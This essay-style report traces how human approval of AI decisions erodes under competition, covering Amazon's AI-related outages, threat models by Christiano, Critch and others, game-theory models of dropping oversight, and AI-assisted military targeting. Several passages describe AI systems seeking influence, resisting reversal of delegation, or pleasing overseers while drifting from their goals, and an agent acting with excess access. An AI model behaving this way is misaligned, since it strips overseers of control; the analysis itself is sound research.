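Review by a colleague worked partly because writing code took longer than reading it, and AI agents have changed that. In 2025 Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers. Heavy AI use was associated with 98% more merged pull requests, 91% longer review times and 9% more bugs per developer. Bugs rose far less than output, so these figures do not show that reviewers became careless, though some bugs take months to appear. A DORA survey of nearly 5,000 people that year linked AI use with faster delivery but less stable systems. This is also a correlation, with the same weaknesses as the findings on boards.

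Reviewers may also have less time to concentrate. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which makes work-monitoring software. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled and their uninterrupted work fell by 9%. The study covered many occupations, so it is only weak evidence about code review in particular.

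Companies have begun to focus human review on riskier changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team developing Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses several layers of automatic checks and AI reviewers, and asks for human approval depending on the risk of the change. The team aims to spend less time on manual review without causing more faults or outages. OpenAI's Codex team went further and made human review optional. Under either policy, a dangerous change may never reach a person if the system mistakes it for a routine one.

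### Did Amazon restore senior sign-off?

Amazon confirmed that it added one approval requirement after an incident in December 2025 interrupted a service that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, use to track their spending. Employees told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem without intervening. According to Futurism's summary of that report, the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they usually would. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role that had given too much access, and said any tool could have caused the same problem. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident, a claim Amazon called "entirely false", according to GeekWire.

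Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", where production means the systems customers use. The Stack points out that Amazon did not define "peer" or say whether the rule covered access by an AI agent.

Evidence for a similar rule in Amazon's shops is weaker. After four severe incidents in one week of March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this. According to Amazon, none of the incidents it reviewed involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

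Internal Amazon documents describe a broader tightening of controls. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and announced "controlled friction" for the most important systems. Roytburg reports that a draft for the weekly operations meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of the documents, describes a 90-day reset covering about 335 systems. Engineers had to get two reviewers for a change, record the change in an approval tool and pass automatic checks based on Amazon's reliability rules.

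Amazon's denial and the reported reset may both be accurate. Amazon denied introducing a rule for engineers who use AI, while the reported reset applied to every change to 335 important systems. The available evidence indicates that Amazon temporarily returned to stricter human review, but does not establish that it required senior sign-off specifically for AI-assisted work.

The damage also suggests that such a rule would have been too narrow. An incident on 2 March, which the documents attribute partly to Amazon's AI assistant Q, led to about 120,000 lost orders, according to NDTV. An outage three days later led to 6.3 million lost orders. The documents attribute it to a change that somebody released without the formal documentation and approval process. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, requiring sign-off for AI-assisted changes would not have prevented the larger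 loss. A second reviewer might not have caught the wiki error either, unless that person knew the page was out of date.

Requiring two reviewers per change also takes more staff time, and Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. A 90-day reset starting in March would have ended in June. That month, a senior Amazon security engineer argued that human approval of AI actions breaks down with repetition because people are inconsistent (Hembree, 2026, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*). *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to value results for customers above the amount of AI they use. It also describes an AWS team that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

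## The argument that competition removes people from decisions, 2016 to 2026

Amazon was able to tighten its approval rules after a bad week, and Citigroup was able to add a hard block in 11 days. From 2016 onwards, several writers on AI argued that competition may take this freedom away. If an organisation's rivals let machines act without waiting for a person, it would have to do the same or fall behind, even if its managers thought this was unsafe. The writers warned that enough such choices could end in catastrophe. The argument was at first about weapons and later covered whole economies.

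### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, compared weapons that wait for a person's approval with weapons that select and attack targets on their own in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He judged each by the damage it could do between starting to fail and being corrected by a person. If a weapon stops for approval before each shot, somebody has a chance to notice the first mistake, whereas a weapon that fires on its own can repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon of the same design may be repeating it too. Patriot's operators did not prevent the friendly-fire losses of 2003, but Scharre credits them with stopping the system after two mistakes, before it could make many more.

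Competition adds to the danger because opponents hide their software from each other. Neither side can test how the two systems will interact, and each has reason to try to trick the other's. Scharre cited the trading programs of the 2010 Flash Crash as a precedent. Stock exchanges can stop everybody at once, but in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". By 2018, he was calling the danger a "flash war" in Foreign Policy. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said the pressure behind it is that when one side speeds up, the other has to as well.

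His example of what a person can add is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an automatic warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov had orders to report the attack to his superiors. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Nobody knows how his superiors would have responded to a report of an attack.

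Scharre also conceded that people add less when they have less time. In 2016 a chess player working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but not in games that left the player only 30 to 60 seconds to think. In those games the person added nothing and might introduce errors. Scharre expected the time a person needs to contribute to rise as computers improved. If so, approvers will need more time to be useful while their rivals leave them less.

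### Decisions that nobody can check

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, described a similar process in peacetime in *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay presents two slower routes to disaster in place of the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they cannot. A police force could, for example, use it to reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence. These systems come to dominate the institutions that use them, and the institutions may then break down suddenly.

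Both routes make approval harder, because the approver sees the measured result but may not understand how the system achieved it. As Christiano describes it, the approver can either sign and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. The approver would lose little by refusing if nobody else were signing. In Christiano's view, competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, because without it, people with secure property could wait.

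Christiano also expects large-scale delegation to be hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. Almost every worker in the world would then be an AI that did not want the delegation reversed, and together these AIs would be far more powerful than humans and could prevent a reversal.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, told the most detailed version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), which describes an imagined "production web" of automated companies.

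1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their entire job, including settling conflicts among staff.
2. Firms that automate little begin to fall behind. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes even the chief executive.
3. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade increasingly with each other because they close deals faster. Robotic manufacturers join them, and the group no longer needs anything from outside. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers.
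4. Waiting for banks run by people now wastes time, so the firms switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they relied on.
5. People enjoy a flood of cheap goods. Company boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content, and it is hard to prove harm in court when consumers seem better off.
6. People finally agree that the firms are pursuing the wrong goals, but by then they depend on the firms' facilities, which are also well defended.
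7. The firms use up or destroy resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries attract the firms with looser rules, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose influence. A faster version takes months instead of years.

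Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, company or machine. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who leads. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than keeping one member away, and Critch thinks the same could be true of AI. Fixing or shutting down one company's system would leave the competitive pressure in place, and another company would take the next step.

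In the discussion below the essay, Critch described what would happen to approval inside one of these firms. An automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match the board's wishes. The board finds these meetings slow and tells it to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match those wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop skipping these meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

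Critch also tells two versions of a flash war. In one, machines retaliate automatically against any attack they detect. In the other, people watch the machines' output and have public instructions to retaliate with everything if it shows an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Petrov made a difference because he disobeyed his instructions, but the people in the second version follow theirs. They have formal authority, but their governments had already made the decision when they wrote the instructions.

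### Races and gradual disempowerment

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, lists the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organisational accidents and AI systems that escape control. In both military and corporate races, competitors let AI systems make decisions they would rather make themselves, because losing looks worse than the added risk. The paper's proposed remedies include human oversight of high-stakes decisions and international coordination.

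Kulveit and colleagues (2025) went further in a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, people lose influence because machines become the more competitive choice in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and even companionship. This can happen even if no AI seeks power or plans with others. The losses reinforce one another, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn affect the economy. Each replacement may look reasonable, but together they could permanently remove people's influence over the systems they live in.

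### A game between two firms

These works share an argument in four steps. Approval takes time. Those who drop it gain an advantage over those who keep it. The others then drop it too, and after that nobody can bring it back alone. A simple game shows what the argument depends on. Two firms each decide whether to keep a human approval requirement, and each cell gives firm A's payoff first:

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
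|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops approval** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B keeps human approval, firm A earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A earns 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A is better off dropping it either way, and so is B. Both therefore drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. A firm that then restores approval alone earns 1.

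Large enough liability removes the incentive to drop approval. Suppose each firm must pay for the harm that its unapproved actions cause, and expects to pay *L*. Dropping approval now earns 4 − *L* or 2 − *L*, so both firms keep approval whenever *L* is greater than 1. A 1% chance of an accident with damages of 300 gives an *L* of 3, well above 1. But a firm that would be bankrupt after paying 60 expects to pay only 0.6, so it still gains by dropping approval. Compulsory insurance could correct this, provided insurers can cover the damage and charge riskier firms more.

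A common rule works much the same way. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 10 for the expected penalty to exceed 1. The rule also has to cover both firms, because a rule that binds only A leaves A with 1 and B with 4. Market-wide trading halts meet this condition, since no trader gains by continuing while the others wait. Nominal approval is harder to police because inspectors still find the signatures.

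The firms may also keep approval without a regulator if they face the same choice repeatedly. Each can promise to keep approval for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the promise earns 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. But each firm has to be able to see whether the other has kept approval, and nominal approval makes that difficult too.

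*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that know automation reduces workers' income and therefore consumer spending. The firms still automate more than would be best for them jointly, because each one bears only part of the lost spending. The model is about jobs, not approvals, but it shows why a clear warning may not be enough to change behaviour. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory problems for testing AI models, includes a dilemma of the same form. Two AI platforms must choose between phasing in automation with protections for workers and automating fully as fast as they can. If both automate fully, they risk social unrest and emergency bans, with regulators acting only after the damage has occurred.

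### Rivals and teammates

Pressure inside a team differs from pressure between rivals because the members of a team usually have the same owner, while the two firms in the game have separate ones. If a sub-agent's wait for approval sets the team back by 1 and prevents an expected loss of 2, the owner gains by keeping the check and can order everyone to respect it. An owner may still drop the check, because they see the delay every day but not the loss it prevents. The owner can correct that error of judgement without a treaty, as Amazon did with its reported 90-day reset.

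Waiting for human approval does more harm to a team that has rivals, because customers can leave for a competitor whose agents don't stop. Competition can therefore add to the pressure inside the team to drop approvals, although the two pressures need different remedies. More reviewers or better-designed tasks will shorten the wait inside a team, but they will not stop a rival from gaining by having no reviewers at all.

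Scharre and Hendrycks describe pressure between rivals. Christiano mostly does too, although influence-seeking systems could also grow inside a single organisation. Kulveit and colleagues describe competition between people and machines for the same roles, and between the institutions that choose between them. Critch describes both pressure from rivals and pressure to coordinate. Firms automate their management in the second step because competitors have done so, but they abandon the banks in the fourth because their trading partners are waiting, which would put pressure on them even if they had no rivals. None of these arguments uses measurements of how teams of AI agents behave.

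### How strong the pressure is

The game assumes that dropping approval gives a large advantage, and Christiano doubted this in the discussion of Critch's essay. He compared looking after human interests to saving slightly less of one's income. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of income and one investor saves 95%. Christiano estimated that the second investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is nearer a third.) An organisation could withstand a disadvantage of that size for a very long time. Another reader objected that large companies can survive for years without being efficient, and that customers may turn against automation.

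The comparison fits markets in which a small delay loses a small amount of business, but not the work of a market maker or an air-defence crew, for whom waiting a few seconds can defeat the purpose of acting. In most software work, a release that is a day late still has nearly all its value. The structural argument is therefore much stronger for urgent decisions than for others, and nobody who made it measured how common urgent decisions are.

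### Whether handing over a decision loses control

A 2025 essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, challenges the assumption that people lose control when they hand over decisions. A well-aligned AI system, one that reliably pursues what the people it works for want, may serve them better than they could serve themselves. The essay compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Its author accepts that competition could leave most people powerless while a few owners and officials keep control. To the author, everyone losing power despite solved alignment seemed about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

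Christiano raised a similar objection to Critch. He argued that an automated chief executive that keeps its board content at every meeting, while drifting further from what the board really wants, is a standard example of a misaligned system. In his view, researchers should therefore fix the system, and competition would do much less harm if they succeeded. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a nearly aligned system can still fail. If a system acts as its owners would wish in 99.99% of decisions, the chance that it does so a million times in a row is practically zero. But most of the roughly 100 failures expected in a million decisions might be small and easy to reverse, so the result depends on whether anyone is still checking for them.

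Jan Kulveit replied to the 2025 essay by asking whom the systems would be aligned to. Britain's tax authority descends from offices that collected customs for the king in about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. Today the authority collects them in the monarch's name, but the monarch neither sets them nor decides how the money is spent. An AI system that serves the state as an institution could leave ministers in the same position, signing what it prepares. One that serves a particular president would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship.

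Another reader pointed out that English kings did not give up power without a fight. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Kulveit's example shows that formal authority can last for centuries after real authority is gone, but it is much weaker evidence that real authority is lost gradually and peacefully.

### Who pays for accidents

Competition is less dangerous if a firm that drops its checks suffers the consequences itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game with this property. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine on average. Over nine rounds, a company that always chooses unsafe development advances 13.5, compared with 9 for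 one that always chooses safe development.

The unsafe choice also earns a company more in every round, whatever its rival does. However, a company that makes unsafe choices builds up its own risk of losing everything at the end, including any prize. If that risk is high enough, companies in this game can have good reason to be careful even without a regulator. The study had AI models play the game and found that they followed more extreme and less varied policies than people do. Firms that rely on similar models for advice about a race could therefore all make the same mistake.

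Knight Capital bore most of the cost of its faulty router, while CrowdStrike's update disrupted hospitals and airlines that had no part in deciding how to release it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms will keep the gains from automation and leave others exposed to rare catastrophes. It also predicts that a firm's value will depend increasingly on its ability to take on such risks for its customers. That would help with losses a firm can pay for, but no firm could cover the losses from a flash war.

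Another reason approval may be hard to restore, according to the same paper, is that people learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it. Firms that automate junior jobs will therefore have fewer people later who can check the machines. Even after a firm reinstated the approval rule, it could need years to train the approvers. The paper suggests that AI could speed up this training by making it cheaper to experiment and find talent.

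### Who could stop it

Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion of Critch's essay, argued that a few governments have enough power to stop such a race. They regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would warn these governments' leaders that the race was about to kill them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that only a few states and companies lead in AI and they will face each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

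Critch was less confident. In 2021 he personally estimated a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system. The 2025 essay also describes an obstacle to its own solution. Before two countries can trust an agreement, each needs its AI to inspect the other's, including the training data and code. Neither will allow this, because the inspecting AI might pass on secrets, and neither can prove its own AI is safe until the other has inspected it.

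Regulators have bound all competitors in a market at once, as the American rule on market access did, but common rules do not always protect human approval. The European Union's ten-second limit on instant payments and ICAO's requirement that pilots follow TCAS applied to everyone, and both removed a human decision. Even when regulators can make competitors act together, they must still decide whether human approval justifies the delay.

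Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for leaving out opposition. In both accounts, feedback makes the danger worse but never slows it down, and society slides towards disaster without a serious fight. Jedlička borrows the military historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through. He expects the prospect of powerful AI to provoke conflict and political movements, possibly before the technology arrives. His historical comparisons show that people have often redirected a technology, but not that they usually do so in time. Critch and Christiano both argue that it becomes too late once people depend on the machines.

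Jedlička also stresses that people act on their interpretation of events, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expectations make no difference in the game above, because dropping approval is the better choice whatever the rival does. But suppose customers distrust a firm that drops approval while its rival keeps it, and this lowers the firm's payoff by 1.5. Dropping approval alone now yields 2.5, less than the 3 from keeping it. Each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so the outcome is stable if both keep approval or if both drop it. In such a market, a widespread belief that competition will remove people from decisions could help make it happen.

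## AI-assisted targeting, 2017 to 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and within 24 hours American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets. That was ten times as many as they could have struck before they had the Maven Smart System, an AI-assisted targeting program, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In Iran the software prepared decisions for people to approve, unlike the weapons Scharre had warned about, which choose and attack targets on their own. The military has published little about how closely people reviewed those decisions.

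### From detection to strike

The kill chain is the military term for the process from detecting a target to destroying it. The table combines the steps described by CSIS with those in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute.

| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Mark a possible target in satellite or drone images | Analysts check the label |
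| Identify | Combine the images with radar, intercepted signals and older records | Analysts decide what the object is and propose it as a target |
| Vet | Compare the record with public maps, as some experts propose | Analysts check the underlying intelligence, if the command asks them to |
| Plan | Rank aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and estimate harm to civilians | An operator picks an option |
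| Approve | Show the target and the plan on one screen | A commander decides whether to strike |
| Strike | Pass on the order | A crew carries it out |
| Assess | Review damage reports and propose new targets | Analysts judge the result |

The commander's decision is the required human approval. American doctrine requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilian ones but makes vetting optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Other people have usually settled what a target is before it reaches the commander. A commander who sees "naval facility" on the screen can judge whether a naval facility is worth striking, but cannot tell from the entry that the building is now used for something else.

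Time, volume and coordination can all put pressure on the decision to approve a strike. A missile launcher on a road may drive away within minutes, which leaves little time to decide. A long target list means many strikes to approve. Coordination adds pressure because tankers, jamming aircraft and bombers keep to a joint timetable during an attack. If nobody has approved the strike on an air-defence site along the route, every aircraft due to fly past it may have to wait.

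### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone footage than its analysts could watch. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes them searching frame by frame for objects that might be visible only for a moment. Google, the first main contractor, left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and the data company Palantir took its place. Maven grew from software that recognised objects in video into a system that also combines other intelligence and plans strikes. By 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

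Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to do targeting work in "about eight or nine systems" and moved detections between them by hand. In Maven, a user can select a target the software has detected, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. The handovers were slow, but each one showed the target to another person who might question it. Because nobody had designed them as checks, they disappeared without anyone having to decide to remove a check.

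An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, and CSIS gives no error rate for either cell.

Software can speed up target preparation without making decisions worse. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that people once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If a target took 100 hours at that ratio and software cut the collecting from 97 hours to 10, analysts could double their analysis from 3 hours to 6 and still finish in 16, about six times as fast. This example shows how Maven could speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", as CSIS says it can. But a command can also use the time saved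 to prepare more targets.

Speeding up the other steps also makes human approval a larger share of the total time. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply and apply only to preparation, a target that once needed ten hours of staff work would need 12 minutes. A 15-minute human review would then grow from about 2% of the total time to more than half. The review would take no longer than before, but it would be the obvious step to shorten next.

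### A thousand targets a day

The attack's pace of a thousand strikes a day works out to one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners can examine a fixed site such as a headquarters months before a war. If each target received 15 minutes of review (an assumed figure), a thousand would take 250 hours. In a cell of 20 people, each person would have to review targets for 12.5 hours and do nothing else. A command with thousands of staff could easily find 250 hours, so the number of strikes alone does not prove that review was shallow. Review would become shallow if commanders cut the number of reviewers as sharply as the exercises had cut the rest of the cell.

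The pace later fell. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take about 86 hours a day. Later targets may still have been harder to review well, because the planners had less time to prepare them. Klare writes that the system can read damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

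The military has not published how many people reviewed targets, how long they took or how many targets they rejected. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order, and RUSI calls the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Pigman on how Maven had performed. The number of rejected targets would be especially useful, although a low number could mean either careless reviewers or well-prepared lists.

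RUSI says that no algorithm turns raw data into a finished, approved target. Separate tools help with separate tasks, some much more automated than others, and commanders and analysts remain accountable for the result. RUSI cautions against the more dramatic headlines. The Decoder, for example, reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But RUSI also worries that when people and machines depend on each other and work at different speeds, the technology may start to drive the decisions. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

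### Lavender

The most detailed allegation that humans approved targets in name only concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers described Lavender, a system that used surveillance data to rate how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that, at its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

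According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the data behind each name. An officer might spend 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One of the six officers described the human role as "a stamp of approval". The pressure they described came mainly from their superiors' repeated demands for more targets.

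The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the rules.

If the error rate in the sample applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Confirming that a target was male would catch some women among them, but not men who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. Reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each.

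The officers and the military contradict each other on what Lavender does. Their accounts of the checks could both be accurate, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. The officers are anonymous and the military has released no record of how long reviewers took, so outsiders cannot tell how common the 20-second check was.

### The school in Minab

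On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) gives a reported toll of at least 175 people, including about 120 children, which would make it the U.S. military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

The public knows the investigators' findings only through officials and other people who spoke to reporters. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault and that the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. The list described the site as an Iranian naval facility,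 which it had been years earlier.

An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder reports that the analyst recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. If the systems had been connected, the note might have reached whoever approved the strike.

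A more serious allegation comes from sources cited in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. They said that databases flagged intelligence on possible targets in Iran as badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were soft blocks, like those that Citigroup's trader overrode. A hard block could have held back every target without a recent image until somebody obtained one. That might have held back much of the list, since The Decoder notes that target data used in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Commanders about to open a campaign would have had a strong reason to override the block if they could.

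Accounts conflict on AI's part in the strike on the Iranian school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role unclear. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a piece in a partisan newsletter, relayed a Bloomberg investigation into the unreleased report. According to the piece, investigators listed overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts, so its title goes further than the findings. RUSI thinks AI tools almost certainly helped with some part of the strike, such as planning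 or the choice of weapon, but attributes the error to people who failed to check old data.

It remains unknown whether software put the school on the list or only passed on an entry that people had made years before. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder could not establish whether the command carried out the optional vetting. It is also not public how long the approving commander spent on this target, or whether the warnings appeared on the commander's own screen.

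More time might not have saved the school. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes rereading the same database entry would have found it consistent, but might have seen the mistake within seconds on a current satellite image. Some targeting experts therefore want software to compare each target with public maps and refer any mismatch to a person. Fewer people are now trained to notice mismatches themselves. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism and that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

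The military was also slow to learn from the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always does a full review of the intelligence after a strike this important, but Cohen reports that nobody had requested one by early July. An official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Central Command had had the investigation's findings since April, but only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told the investigators. That information could have helped commanders who were still approving strikes on Iran.

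### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Countries are still discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons. The main American rule is an internal policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and revised in January 2023. It requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

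The US standard of "appropriate" human judgement does not require a person to approve each strike. In 2018 the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, and then let it choose its targets.

The directive's categories depend on what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. If an operator can monitor and stop it, as with Patriot in automatic mode, the directive calls it operator-supervised, which is a form of veto control. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before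 use in the field, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this in cases of urgent military need. These officials approve a type of weapon in advance and do not review individual strikes.

Maven probably falls outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons, because it recommends targets but carries no weapon. A missile that a commander fires at a site from Maven's list counts as semi-autonomous at most, because a person selected the target, even if they looked at it for only 20 seconds.

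The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can also depend more on policy than on engineering. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the military classes some weapons as semi-autonomous, even though they could act alone, because of how its policy has crews use them. The Pentagon could remove the human decision from the use of such a weapon by changing an instruction, without buying anything new.

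In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is closer to veto control than to approval, because a system that acts first and lets a person correct it afterwards would meet it. The update was due in early September, but by early December no version newer than the 2023 text was public.

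Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the deadline a week after the order. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, which might lead allies to withdraw the use of their bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He argued that an enemy who knew this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He also asked about AI targeting recommendations, which the current directive barely addresses.

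The Senate's draft defence bill would put parts of the policy into law. It would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill is vaguer about AI that helps to plan attacks, the kind of system that American forces used most heavily in Iran. For this kind of AI, it would again require appropriate human judgement without specifying what that involves, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

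### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to keep humans involved in weapons decisions through its contract with the Pentagon. It was the first leading AI company to put its models on the military's classified networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language functions. The contract barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. When the contract was renegotiated in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for "any lawful use".

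Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires the Pentagon's other suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, and CSIS called the results so far mixed. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to provide their models for classified use.

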